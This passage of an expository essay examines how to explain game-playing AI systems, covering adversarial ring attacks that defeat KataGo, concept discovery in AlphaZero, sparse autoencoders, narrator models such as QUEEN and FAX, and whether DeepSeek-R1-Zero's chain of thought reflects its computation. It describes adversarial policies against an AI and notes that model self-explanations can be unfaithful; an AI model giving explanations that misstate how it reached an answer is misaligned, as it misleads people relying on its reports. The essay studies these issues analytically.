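| After nine rounds | New ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo increased its search from 4,096 to 65,536 simulations. But every defence failed against at least one newly trained attacker. In the gift attack, which needs no ring, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing.

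To a person, the ring attacks differ only slightly, for example in the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it, and all are about equally easy to answer. The defenders learned to handle some versions and lost to others. Tseng and colleagues conclude, mostly from the lost games, that the networks fail to represent ring shapes. But the differences in layer 26 suggest that the activations do respond to a ring in some way, so the problem may be how the network uses that information. An undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still lists circular groups among the weaknesses of Go programs.

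### How widely must an explanation hold?

The explanation that KataGo judges which groups live predicts its forecasts well in ordinary games. If Wu is right, so does the explanation that it passes counts of liberties along connected stones. If the two explanations agreed in 99.9% of positions, a random sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, one where they differ, and a prediction test on that sample would give both nearly the same score. Only unusual positions can reveal which explanation better describes the computation.

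Rings are rare, which is some reason to discount them as evidence. Wu says that notable cases come up only every few years in top professional play. Wang and colleagues also note that a Go program must have weak spots because perfect play is out of reach, so a single misjudged group would not refute the general explanation. But KataGo's errors are consistent across a whole class of positions, which suggests a different rule rather than an occasional slip. The positions are also legitimate test cases, because every ring in these games arose from legal moves, many of them KataGo's own.

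The range of positions in which an explanation must hold depends on the claim and on who will rely on it. A teacher reviewing an ordinary game can say that KataGo's forecast fell because a group died, and that explanation need only hold for positions like those in the game. Someone deciding whether to trust KataGo against an opponent who wants to beat it needs an explanation that holds in every position the opponent can steer the game into. A claim about the algorithm itself must hold in the positions where rival algorithms give different answers, however rare those positions are.

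Those positions are hard to find by chance, so it makes sense to search for them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a way to do this for models that learn a board game from sequences of moves, in order to test whether such a model keeps track of the board. An adversary plays only legal moves. One version picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another picks the move that causes the largest error in a probe's reading of the board. If the model chooses its moves from the board that the probe reads, sequences that corrupt this reading should also lead to illegal moves. Random legal moves serve as a baseline.

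The same approach would work for an explanation of KataGo. An attacker could look for legal positions where KataGo's forecast differs most from what actually happens to the groups, rather than for ways to win. If a long search found only scattered errors, "it judges which groups live" would be much better supported than it is by ordinary games. If the errors formed a class, as the rings do, the explanation would need to exclude that class or be replaced by one that predicts it.

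## Concepts that have no human name

An explanation that predicts KataGo's errors may need a concept that Go players do not have. The same could be true of any self-taught system, because self-play doesn't force a network to sort positions the way people do. An explanation in familiar terms would then leave out part of the computation, while one in the system's own terms, such as a weighted sum of a few hundred activations, might be faithful but mean nothing to a player. Probes don't solve this problem, because someone has to define a concept before fitting a probe for it.

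Schut and colleagues tried to get around the problem by finding such concepts in AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters by example, without naming them. They published a preprint in 2023 and a journal version with some further figures in 2025. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that has to be useful, which they test by teaching it to another player, and should contain nothing irrelevant. They looked for concepts that appear over a sequence of moves, since those might be the reason for a plan.

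### From search lines to a direction

The method starts from one of the 3,974 positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The tree search supplies the line AlphaZero chose and at least one worse line. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept made the difference, and that the network represents it as a direction v in the activations of one layer. If zₜ⁺ stands for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ for those after t moves of the worse line, the problem is to

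minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Here T is the length of the lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. As with the linear probes, keeping this sum small makes v sparse, which leaves out irrelevant activations. AlphaZero might also choose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, and for such concepts the researchers reverse the inequality.

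The problem as stated has a useless solution, v = 0, which satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm. A margin is needed to exclude it, so in the following example the reading v · z must be at least 1 higher on the chosen line. Suppose the layer has only two activations and each line is two moves long.

| Moves played | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
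| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |

The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0). It gives no weight to the second activation, which is lower on the chosen line after one move and higher after two. If the search also considered a worse line that branches off after the first move and reaches (4, 1), the first activation couldn't separate this position from (4, 2). The solution would then change to v = (1, 1), which gives readings of 4 and 6 on the chosen line and 3, 2 and 5 at the other positions.

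Schut and colleagues include later branches because each one rules out more directions. But a real layer has 16,384 activations and the search lines supply far fewer comparisons, so some direction will almost always satisfy the constraints, even if AlphaZero chose the line for unrelated reasons. Finding one is therefore very weak evidence of a concept, and most of the evidence has to come from what the researchers did next.

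### Filters for teachable and novel concepts

To test whether a concept can be taught, the researchers collect *prototypes*, other positions where the same direction separates the chosen line from a worse one. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, the latest one that agrees with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. They train the student to match the final version's policy on some prototypes, then count how often it picks the final version's move on the rest. They also train a control student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

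This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate directions. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the requirement of low initial agreement, which suggests that most rejected directions picked out positions that earlier networks already played much as AlphaZero does. In the published examples, 50 passes through the prototypes raised the student to a level of agreement that self-play had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach. Students trained on prototypes improved more than the control students, including on random positions, so they must have learned some general chess along with whatever the direction represents.

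The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human players. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varies. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector v from the first k directions of each set. The novelty score is the squared error with the human directions minus the squared error with AlphaZero's, and a concept passes if the score is positive for every k they tested.

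Suppose that in the example above k is 1, and the main direction is (1, 0) for human games and (0.6, 0.8) for AlphaZero's. The multiple of (1, 0) closest to v = (1, 1) is (1, 0) itself, with a squared error of 1. The closest multiple of (0.6, 0.8) is (0.84, 1.12), with a squared error of 0.04. The novelty score is 0.96, so the concept passes. In the study, this filter removed 27.1% of the directions that had survived the first one. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

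The score measures how typical a direction is of each set of games, not whether people know the idea. Grandmasters may understand a kind of position but avoid it because it is hard to play. Schut and colleagues did check that AlphaZero's games are not simply more varied on the board. As raw input, positions from AlphaZero's games span slightly fewer independent directions than positions from human games (728 against 730), but they span more in the layer that supplied many of the concepts (8,269 against 7,857). The researchers also concede that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may be a familiar idea in an unfamiliar setting.

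### Amplifying a concept

Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero's choice depends on the direction. For that, Schut and colleagues changed the activations:

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move towards the concept, and β scales the added vector. With the chosen β of 0.01 and an α of 0.1, the new activations are 90% of the old ones plus a vector 0.1% as long as the old ones.

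They tried this on the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles that people have sorted by theme, with 100 positions for each. Amplifying a theme's direction could raise the share of its puzzles that the policy solved. The improvement was largest for the directions that best separated examples of the theme in positions not used to fit them. Most of the change in the formula comes from shrinking z, which might affect the policy's choice by itself. But the shrinkage is the same for every direction, so it can't explain why the better ones helped more.

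The experiment supports the claim that this method can find directions that influence AlphaZero's play. However, it tested human themes with human labels, and Schut and colleagues do not report the same test for the new concepts. The evidence that AlphaZero uses the new concepts is indirect. They separate its chosen lines from worse ones, and a weaker network can learn from positions selected using them.

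### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players in the study were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have won world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases and never identified the concept behind any puzzle. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeated ones twice.

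| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal version gives the last score as 7 of 15, which would be 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight rises, three ties and two falls add up to a gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts has to be at least 0.3. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence against chance is much weaker than the published figure implies.

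It is also unclear what caused the players' improvement. In a 2025 thesis, Schut acknowledges that the study had no baseline for concepts the players had not been taught. Seeing a dozen surprising moves may simply have encouraged the players to look for more of them. Schut replies that top players already work extensively with chess engines, and that learning to look for the patterns an engine considers would still be a good outcome. The journal version adds that such players routinely search for non-obvious ideas, so they are arguably harder to prime.

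The argument from experience is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain the player who matched none of AlphaZero's first 12 moves and then five of the next 12. General learning is valuable, but defending the result on that ground gives up the claim that the players learned the particular concepts. A few puzzles from untaught concepts in the last phase would have helped show whether they did.

### Matching the move without the reason

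The study counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. This rule probably lowered the players' scores, because in the last phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. It also gave players credit for moves they had chosen without seeing AlphaZero's plan. In one first-phase puzzle, the grandmaster pushed a pawn to g4, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero's calculations continued with a quiet queen move to g2 and a slow advance of two pawns. The grandmaster had understood the general plan, but said of the queen move that "it didn't occur to me". In the last phase, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle for that concept.

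In the success described in most detail, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before being taught a concept and two of four afterwards. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to g5, provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and retreats the bishop to e3, where the grandmaster would have put it at once. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn move to h6 has weakened Black's king. In another, White prepares to push a pawn in front of its own king. After the teaching, the grandmaster found a bishop move that ties a black rook to the defence of a pawn.

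A chess teacher could explain each of these moves, but it is hard to see what makes them examples of one concept. The researchers admit this. Their description mentions better piece placement, restriction of the opponent and the use of tactical weaknesses, which are features of much strong chess. The player's two additional correct answers out of four could mean that the player learned something specific that nobody can yet put into words, or only that the player became readier to consider quiet preparatory moves.

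People can learn from a system's moves without identifying its concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, cites research showing that Go players improved after AlphaGo by breaking with traditional strategies. Schut's thesis raises the same possibility for chess and suggests that, if the aim is to advance human understanding, it may not matter exactly what the AI system knows. That is a reasonable view of teaching, but what the system knows does matter when explaining AlphaZero's move, because a lesson can improve someone's play even if it has nothing to do with why AlphaZero made the move.

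### Contrastive sparse autoencoders

Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for each position. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a whole dictionary of features from many positions at once, also without labels. It is a small network that rewrites activations h as a sum of features, few of which are active at a time, by minimizing

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where f lists the strengths of the features, ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly training favours sparsity. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, adapted the idea to lines from Leela's search. Each input joins the activations for the starting position to those for a later position, taken from either the best line or a worse one. Some features, c, should capture what the two lines have in common, and the others, d, should capture what distinguishes them. Training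 enforces the division by adding a contrastive term:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the best and worse lines, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A common feature with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 on the two lines adds 0.3 to this term. A distinguishing feature with the same strengths adds 0.4, but one that is inactive on either line adds nothing.

If the division worked, the d-features would reveal which line was better and the c-features would not. Poupart tested this with a linear probe on unseen examples. The probe's F1 score was 0.566 with the d-features and 0.537 with the c-features. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally common. Poupart writes that the c-features did better, but this contradicts the paper's table. Some c-features had also overfitted to particular lines, so they worked rather like look-up tables.

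The low scores suggest that these features have little to do with why Leela's search prefers one line to another, though a better-trained autoencoder might find more relevant ones. They are also a reason for caution about the directions in AlphaZero, because a method can contrast good lines with bad ones throughout training and still learn features that barely distinguish them in new positions. Schut and colleagues' filters give their concepts stronger support than this, but discard nearly all the candidates.

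### How a feature gets its name

A sparse autoencoder only numbers its features, so someone has to name them. Poupart looked at the boards on which a feature was strongest, and picked a few features by hand to discuss. One seemed to concern protection. On one board it was active on a king, on a traditionally safe square for that king and along the path between them. On another, the black king was in serious danger, and Poupart suggests that bringing back the queen might be a safe move. "Protection" fits both boards, but several other descriptions might too. Both boards were also among the 16 that activated the feature most, so a name based on them may not describe what the feature does at ordinary strengths. Lin and colleagues checked their labels with written rules and found that some labels were much broader than the features.

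Researchers can avoid reading too much into a few boards by comparing features with a fixed list of concepts. *Playing Dumb* (2026) does this for Maia-2, a network trained on human games. It uses dictionaries of 16,384 features and measures how well the best single feature detects each of 93 labelled chess concepts. But a feature can only get a name that is on the list. The researchers also kept the version of each dictionary that best matched the list. This suits their aim of steering the network with known concepts, but in a search for unfamiliar concepts it could discard the more informative dictionary.

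Schut and colleagues describe new concepts by their relation to named ones. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent, through words such as "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". For each of AlphaZero's concepts, a regression finds the human concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. The concept with the bishop and queen manoeuvres was most strongly linked to space and to recapturing pieces. But the full graph of these links contains 180,609 of them, which is 29% of all possible links and an average of about 228 from each concept. Mentioning only the two strongest makes the concept sound much more familiar than the full graph does. The links also show only which concepts occur together, so they could be accurate even if AlphaZero computes the new concept without using space.

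Researchers often use one language model to name the features of another. In the procedure that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, the naming model reads texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and proposes what the first group has in common. A model then marks further texts for that concept, and researchers measure how well the marks match the texts on which the feature is strong. The paper argues that sparse autoencoders are better at finding unknown concepts than at detecting or steering known ones. But it calls a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand, such as surprise as a predictor of clicks on headlines, and such a concept may be entirely familiar once found. If a concept had no human name, the procedure would still produce an ordinary phrase for it, and low agreement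 might be the only sign that the phrase was wrong.

Readers bring their own understanding to the words in an explanation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, discuss a unit in a language model that became known as the "sentiment neuron" because its activity correlated with the sentiment of a text. They would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined. They consider the objection that existing words are enough because a long description can replace a missing term. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, as they would be if we had to describe a house each time instead of using the word "house". This is a good argument for new words once people understand a concept. Before then, a new word is useful mainly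 because it prevents a false impression, but it doesn't explain the concept.

All three authors later helped to test whether a language model can define such a word itself. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to Google's Gemma-3-4B and trained only the numbers that represent it, until using the word in a request produced the intended behaviour, such as single-sentence answers. They then asked the model what the word meant, replaced the word with the model's reply, and measured how much of the effect remained. Across seven concepts, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change in behaviour, the model's longer descriptions 83%, and its first suggested synonym 25%.

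One synonym for the word trained to produce single-sentence answers was "lack". When asked for "a lack answer", Gemma cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for another Google model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, fell from 37 to 4. An English speaker would be unlikely to guess that "lack" means "brief". The researchers also trained a word to produce incorrect answers, and the model described those answers as incomplete, with truncated sentences and missing words. That description changed the model's behaviour even more than the word did, but a person who read it would expect garbled text rather than false statements. A description can therefore pass a causal test on the model and still mislead people, so it also needs to be tested on human readers. None of this can be tried on AlphaZero, because it does not use language.

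Researchers may also name a feature that another sparse autoencoder would not find. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A feature that appears in one training run but not the next may reflect the autoencoder more than the network under study, and a memorable name would make this harder to notice.

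An explanation of a move can use an unnamed concept if it identifies the concept in some other way. In one position, AlphaZero moves its queen to c1, where most players would capture on h5. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the move as roughly piece manoeuvres that span the board, but say that any label oversimplifies it. Someone could number the direction that represents the concept in the network, and publish it with positions that score high on it, similar positions that score low, and the policy's output when the direction is removed. Players could then test whether they recognize the concept in new positions. If removing the direction didn't change the policy's preference for the queen move, the concept would not explain that preference.

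## Explanations in words written by another model

Most people who want to know why an engine played a move want a few sentences of explanation, not a numbered direction and some example positions. Engines such as AlphaZero cannot write these sentences, so a second model, the narrator, usually writes them. Because the narrator is a separate network from the one that produced the move, its explanation can be faithful only if it has some information about how the engine chose.

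### Reasons borrowed from human players

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) built an early narrator for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. The researchers recorded 12 people playing the game and explaining their moves aloud, which produced 225 pairs of an action and a reason. They turned these into a grammar that could write similar sentences for any situation, then trained a network to translate situations into such sentences. In new situations, the network's sentence matched the correct rule of the grammar 69 to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have matched 17 to 20% of the time.

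A match means only that the network produced the kind of sentence a human player would have said. The network received the move and the layout of the game before and after it, but nothing from the agent's computation. Two agents that made the same move in the same situation would therefore get the same explanation, even if one was avoiding a car and the other was following a memorized route. Ehsan and colleagues define a rationalization as what a person would most likely say in the agent's place, and state that it need not reflect how the agent decided.

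In the same study, 53 people watched three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves, and one displayed utility values, which are numerical estimates of how good each action is. Participants were most satisfied with the rationalizations and least satisfied with the utility values. If the agent used those values to choose its actions, participants ranked lowest the only output that came from its computation.

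Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected over 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players for a larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation*, and trained two versions of the narrator on them. One version received only the 7×7 area around the frog, which was enough for a reinforcement-learning agent to play well. The other received the whole board. For the same step to the right, the first version's explanation mentioned cars to the left and in front, while the second's mentioned moving to the centre to have more time to react.

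When 65 people compared the two versions, 48 said the whole-board explanations gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the other version. The preferred explanations included information that an agent seeing only the smaller area could not have used. The moves in the study came from human players, so the ratings could measure only how plausible the explanations were. Many participants wanted such explanations from a robot that had made a mistake, and one expected to "fix a problem within that reasoning". An explanation of this kind would describe an imaginary player's reasoning, which would not help them repair the robot.

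### A language model attached to Leela

A language model's explanations of another system are more likely to be faithful if it receives information from inside that system. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) attached a small language model to one of Leela's networks to make QUEEN, which both plays chess and explains its moves. Extra layers let the language model use Leela's activations while it writes. The researchers first trained these layers on questions about the board, such as which pieces attack d5 in the current position or after several moves. They then taught the model to write explanations, starting with several thousand examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

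Seven rounds of further training followed. In each round, QUEEN analysed the positions after three candidate moves, and another language model combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position. QUEEN then trained on this explanation, unless Stockfish rated the line of play in it worse than QUEEN's previous one.

Bhaskar and colleagues evaluate the explanations in three ways:

- **Accuracy** is playing strength. QUEEN reached an estimated rating of 2697 in 32 games, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2730 for the median grandmaster on Lichess.
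- **Substantiation** is the share of QUEEN's principal variations that contain no mistake, defined as a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10%. It was 68.8% on tactical puzzles and 66.6% on ordinary positions.
- **Coherence** is a set of grades from 1 to 5, given by GPT-5.6 Sol. QUEEN matched Sol's own score of 3.51 for discussing the relevant lines, but got only 2.76 for its use of chess concepts, compared with Sol's 3.61. The researchers suggest that invented motifs can persist from one round of training to the next.

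These are sensible measures of chess advice, but none of them tests whether the stated reasons produced the move. Leela's activations affect QUEEN's play. When the researchers replaced them with a written list of the pieces, an early version's rating fell from 1782 to 514. But a program could answer all the training questions from the board and the rules, so training never rewarded QUEEN for correctly describing what Leela's network does with a position.

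The researchers tested whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's preferred move and then attaches a reason. In 1,000 positions that each had at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose Leela's move 46.2% of the time. QUEEN therefore does more than copy, but a model can also choose its own move and add a reason that played no part in the choice. When the two disagree, QUEEN's text gives reasons for a move that Leela did not prefer, so it cannot explain Leela's choice.

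In another experiment, the researchers trained a variant on sentences generated from templates instead of Sol's examples. Stockfish's neural network scored the positions, while the templates described them using the hand-written features that the network had replaced. The reasons were therefore not the basis of the scores, yet this variant played better than the original at all four stages where the researchers compared them.

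### Motifs that hold in new positions

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes BinProp, a method that uses no activations. A language model proposes motifs as short programs that return true or false for any position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". BinProp tests each motif on 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as clearly better for the player to move and 100,000 that it rates as clearly worse. It keeps motifs that are true more often in the better positions and do not largely duplicate one another.

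To explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another, BinProp generates several continuations after each move. It then selects motifs that tend to be true after the preferred move and false after the alternative. A language model turns these motifs into prose.

The evaluation uses 24 new positions for each explanation. Eight preserve the advantage and eight follow the weaker move. The other eight are "nearby negatives", which start with the better move but lose the advantage through a later error. A motif's score is its lowest success rate across the three groups. Suppose "Black has a pawn on d6" gives the right answer for seven of the positions that preserve the advantage, all eight that follow the weaker move, and one nearby negative. Its score is 1/8, or 12.5%, because the pawn is still on d6 in the other seven nearby negatives, even though the advantage is gone.

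When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 directly for motifs, the motifs scored 3.1% on average, compared with 29.6% when the same model was used with BinProp. In Go, where KataGo evaluated the positions, the model's score rose from 15.9% to 31.4%. Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses. The 95% confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9% includes 50%, so the players may have had no real preference.

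Press and Golubev say that they measure how well the ideas distinguish favourable positions from unfavourable ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". A motif with a high score is a well-tested justification. A narrator would score badly if it correctly reported that an engine chose a good move because of a crude rule.

### Can a decoder recover the move?

Parfenova's more modest test requires an explanation to contain enough information to identify the move it explains. The experimenter removes explicit mentions of the move from the explanation, then gives the masked explanation and the position to a language model, called the decoder. *Recoverability* is the share of explanations from which the decoder names the right move. Parfenova tested language models that explained their own moves, but the test works for any narrator because it needs only the position, the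 move and the explanation.

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, chose moves in 200 endgame puzzles and wrote a brief explanation, a calculation and a lesson for each puzzle. Only about half of its moves were legal, and 8% matched the solution. Its poor play helps the test, because a decoder cannot recover a bad move through chess skill alone.

Recoverability was 38 to 40%, depending on the style of explanation, when GPT-4.1-mini was its own decoder. It was only 7 to 8% with Llama-3.3-70B and 6 to 10% with Qwen3-32B. All three decoders recovered the chosen move more often than the correct solution, so the explanations seem to convey something about the choice. But GPT-4.1-mini may have done better partly because it tends to choose the same move again given the same position. Giving it the position alone would have tested this, but Parfenova ran that control only with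 the other two decoders, on 50 of the puzzles.

| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The unmasked explanations improved Llama's result by 63 percentage points over the position alone, and masking reduced this gain to less than 3 points. This smaller gain is about four more correct moves from 150 explanations and could be due to chance. The decoders failed to give a usable move in more than half of the masked cases, which counted as errors. Counting only usable answers, masked explanations raised Llama's score from 9.2 to 16.9% and Qwen's from 1.8 to 5.5%, so some information may remain after masking, but not much.

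Deciding what to mask is hard. The mask in the table left words about promotion in 56.7% of the explanations that Parfenova checked. If a pawn is about to become a queen, the word "promotion" nearly reveals the move, but promotion may also be the real reason for the move. A stricter mask removed these words, and the results were similar.

When Llama was the decoder, explanations of other puzzles led to worse results than no explanation. Parfenova found the same effect when Qwen2.5-32B ranked every legal move in the 50 puzzles. An unrelated brief explanation reduced the share of puzzles where the correct move ranked in the top three from 42% to 26%. This complicates the use of unrelated explanations as a control, because most of the gap between Llama's 7.3% and 0.7% comes from the harm done by the unrelated text.

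Explanations that used familiar chess vocabulary were easier to decode, but their moves were not much better. In pawn endings, recoverability with GPT-4.1-mini was 54.8% when the explanation mentioned a typical theme, such as promotion or king activity, and 25.9% when it did not. The moves were correct in 14.0% and 11.1% of cases, respectively. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned such a theme were also easier to decode, but their moves were correct less often.

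Recoverability is only a proxy for faithfulness. An explanation can let a decoder identify the move by giving a reason the system never used, as the chess teacher's explanation of king to d6 might. A faithful explanation can also fail the test. "The search gave this move 70 of its 100 visits" may be why AlphaZero played it, but a decoder could not work out the move from that. Parfenova therefore presents the test as a check on whether the text preserves information about the decision, not as direct evidence of the model's reasoning.

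### Agents that general knowledge cannot explain

To measure what information a narrator has about a particular agent, a test needs agents that behave differently in the same world. Kim, Mun and colleagues (*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, 2026) built such a benchmark in Crafter, a game in which a player explores, gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three agents with different rewards. Diamond Seeker earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds and Item Hoarder for carrying more items, while Pacifist lost reward for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a situation and a question, such as why the agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

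General knowledge of the game is not enough to answer these questions. In one of the paper's examples, two agents take the same action in the same situation for different reasons. A narrator like the one for Frogger would have to give both the same explanation.

To score each explanation, a language model derives five predictions from it. Each prediction specifies a change to the situation and the action the agent should then take if the explanation is right. The researchers make each change, run the agent and count how many predictions match the agent's actions.

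Kim and colleagues also propose a method, FAX, for checking an explanation before anyone reads it. A language model first drafts an explanation using standard tools, including one that estimates the importance of each input. It then splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent. For example, to test the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, FAX can remove the iron from the situation and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX counts the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it. Claims that pass can stay, and FAX drops those with inconclusive results or marks them as uncertain.

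| Method | Faithfulness score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Tools and a draft, without checking | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Draft revised after general reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluency is almost useless as a sign of faithfulness here. When the researchers scored different revisions of the same drafts together, asking the language model to reflect on its draft made no difference, while FAX scored 0.22 higher than this general reflection. The improvement therefore seems to come from running the agent rather than from a second round of writing.

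The score may still favour FAX. Both FAX and the benchmark work by changing the situation and observing the agent, so an explanation that reports the result of one change could make a similar prediction easy. In a separate test on tabular data, the researchers gave less credit for predictions that copied a change stated in the explanation, but the Crafter score only counts correct predictions. They acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with a narrator that ran the agent as often as FAX does but without targeting particular claims. No people took part, and the same language model wrote the explanations and made the predictions.

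The tests on tabular data show why the benchmark needs unusual agents. They involved explaining programs that predict diabetes, reoffending or credit risk. A language model with no access to these programs scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and about 0.5 for guessing. It could apparently predict much of their behaviour from general knowledge. When the researchers retrained each program without its most important input, the language model's score fell, while FAX's stayed about the same.

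### What a narrator needs

An explanation written by another model can be evidence about a system only if the model that writes it receives information that would differ if the system had reached the same move in another way. The position and the move are not enough. The model needs the search record to explain the search, and activations or the results of interventions to explain the network. In both cases, it also needs to be told which alternative the reader has in mind.

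The narrator may have this information without using it. An experimenter could check by keeping the position and the move fixed but giving the narrator data from a different system that made the same move. If the explanation stays the same although the two systems chose the move for different reasons, it describes neither of them. With QUEEN, an experimenter could alter Leela's activations in a way known to affect one concept and see whether the explanation changes to match. Even if the text changes, the new explanation might also be wrong.

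The final wording needs checking as well. Press and Golubev score the programs behind their motifs but not the prose that readers see, though a script checks the prose for basic facts such as where the pieces stand. Such a check can confirm that White's bishop attacks g6, but testing the claim that Stockfish chose the move because of that attack requires an experiment on Stockfish. FAX tests claims in the draft, but the language model could introduce new ones when it writes the final version.

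Each claim about the system should therefore be tested in a way that could refute it. If no test could refute a claim, such as the claim that an agent "values flexibility", the narrator should leave it out or label it as commentary.

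## Systems that explain themselves

Unlike a game network, a language model can explain its own answers, either in a chain of thought beforehand or in reply to a question afterwards. The same network chooses the answer and writes the explanation, but it can learn to do a task and to talk about it from different parts of its training, so the explanation may not match how it chose the answer. Such explanations are therefore not a reliable substitute for probes and interventions.

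### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to solve problems using rewards, is one of the closest equivalents to AlphaZero among language models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and used a template to instruct it to write out its reasoning before its answer. They rewarded it for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, but did not score the content of the reasoning.

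For each question, the model writes 16 responses, and training compares the reward r of each one with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four are correct. Ignoring the format reward, which is the same for all of them, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A is then 1.73 for the correct responses and −0.58 for the others. As with AlphaZero, the formula rewards results and not reasons, so training makes the whole text of the correct responses more likely, including any pointless step or false reason that didn't prevent a correct answer.

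The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly wrote "wait" before going back over earlier work. In one response it announced an "aha moment" and started the solution again. Guo and colleagues present this as a strategy that nobody taught the model. Rechecking probably helps, since the reward seems to have favoured it, but the words come from earlier training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues say that this text contained a lot of written reasoning, and that some of the pages included answers by OpenAI's models. A person might write "aha" at that point in a solution, so the word is not evidence of a sudden insight inside the network. The method that the reward reinforced may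 also differ from the one the words describe.

The reasoning text was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance. R1's text is easier to follow partly because it was trained to be, so its clarity is not evidence that it is faithful, though this does not make it less faithful either.

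### How Claude adds two numbers

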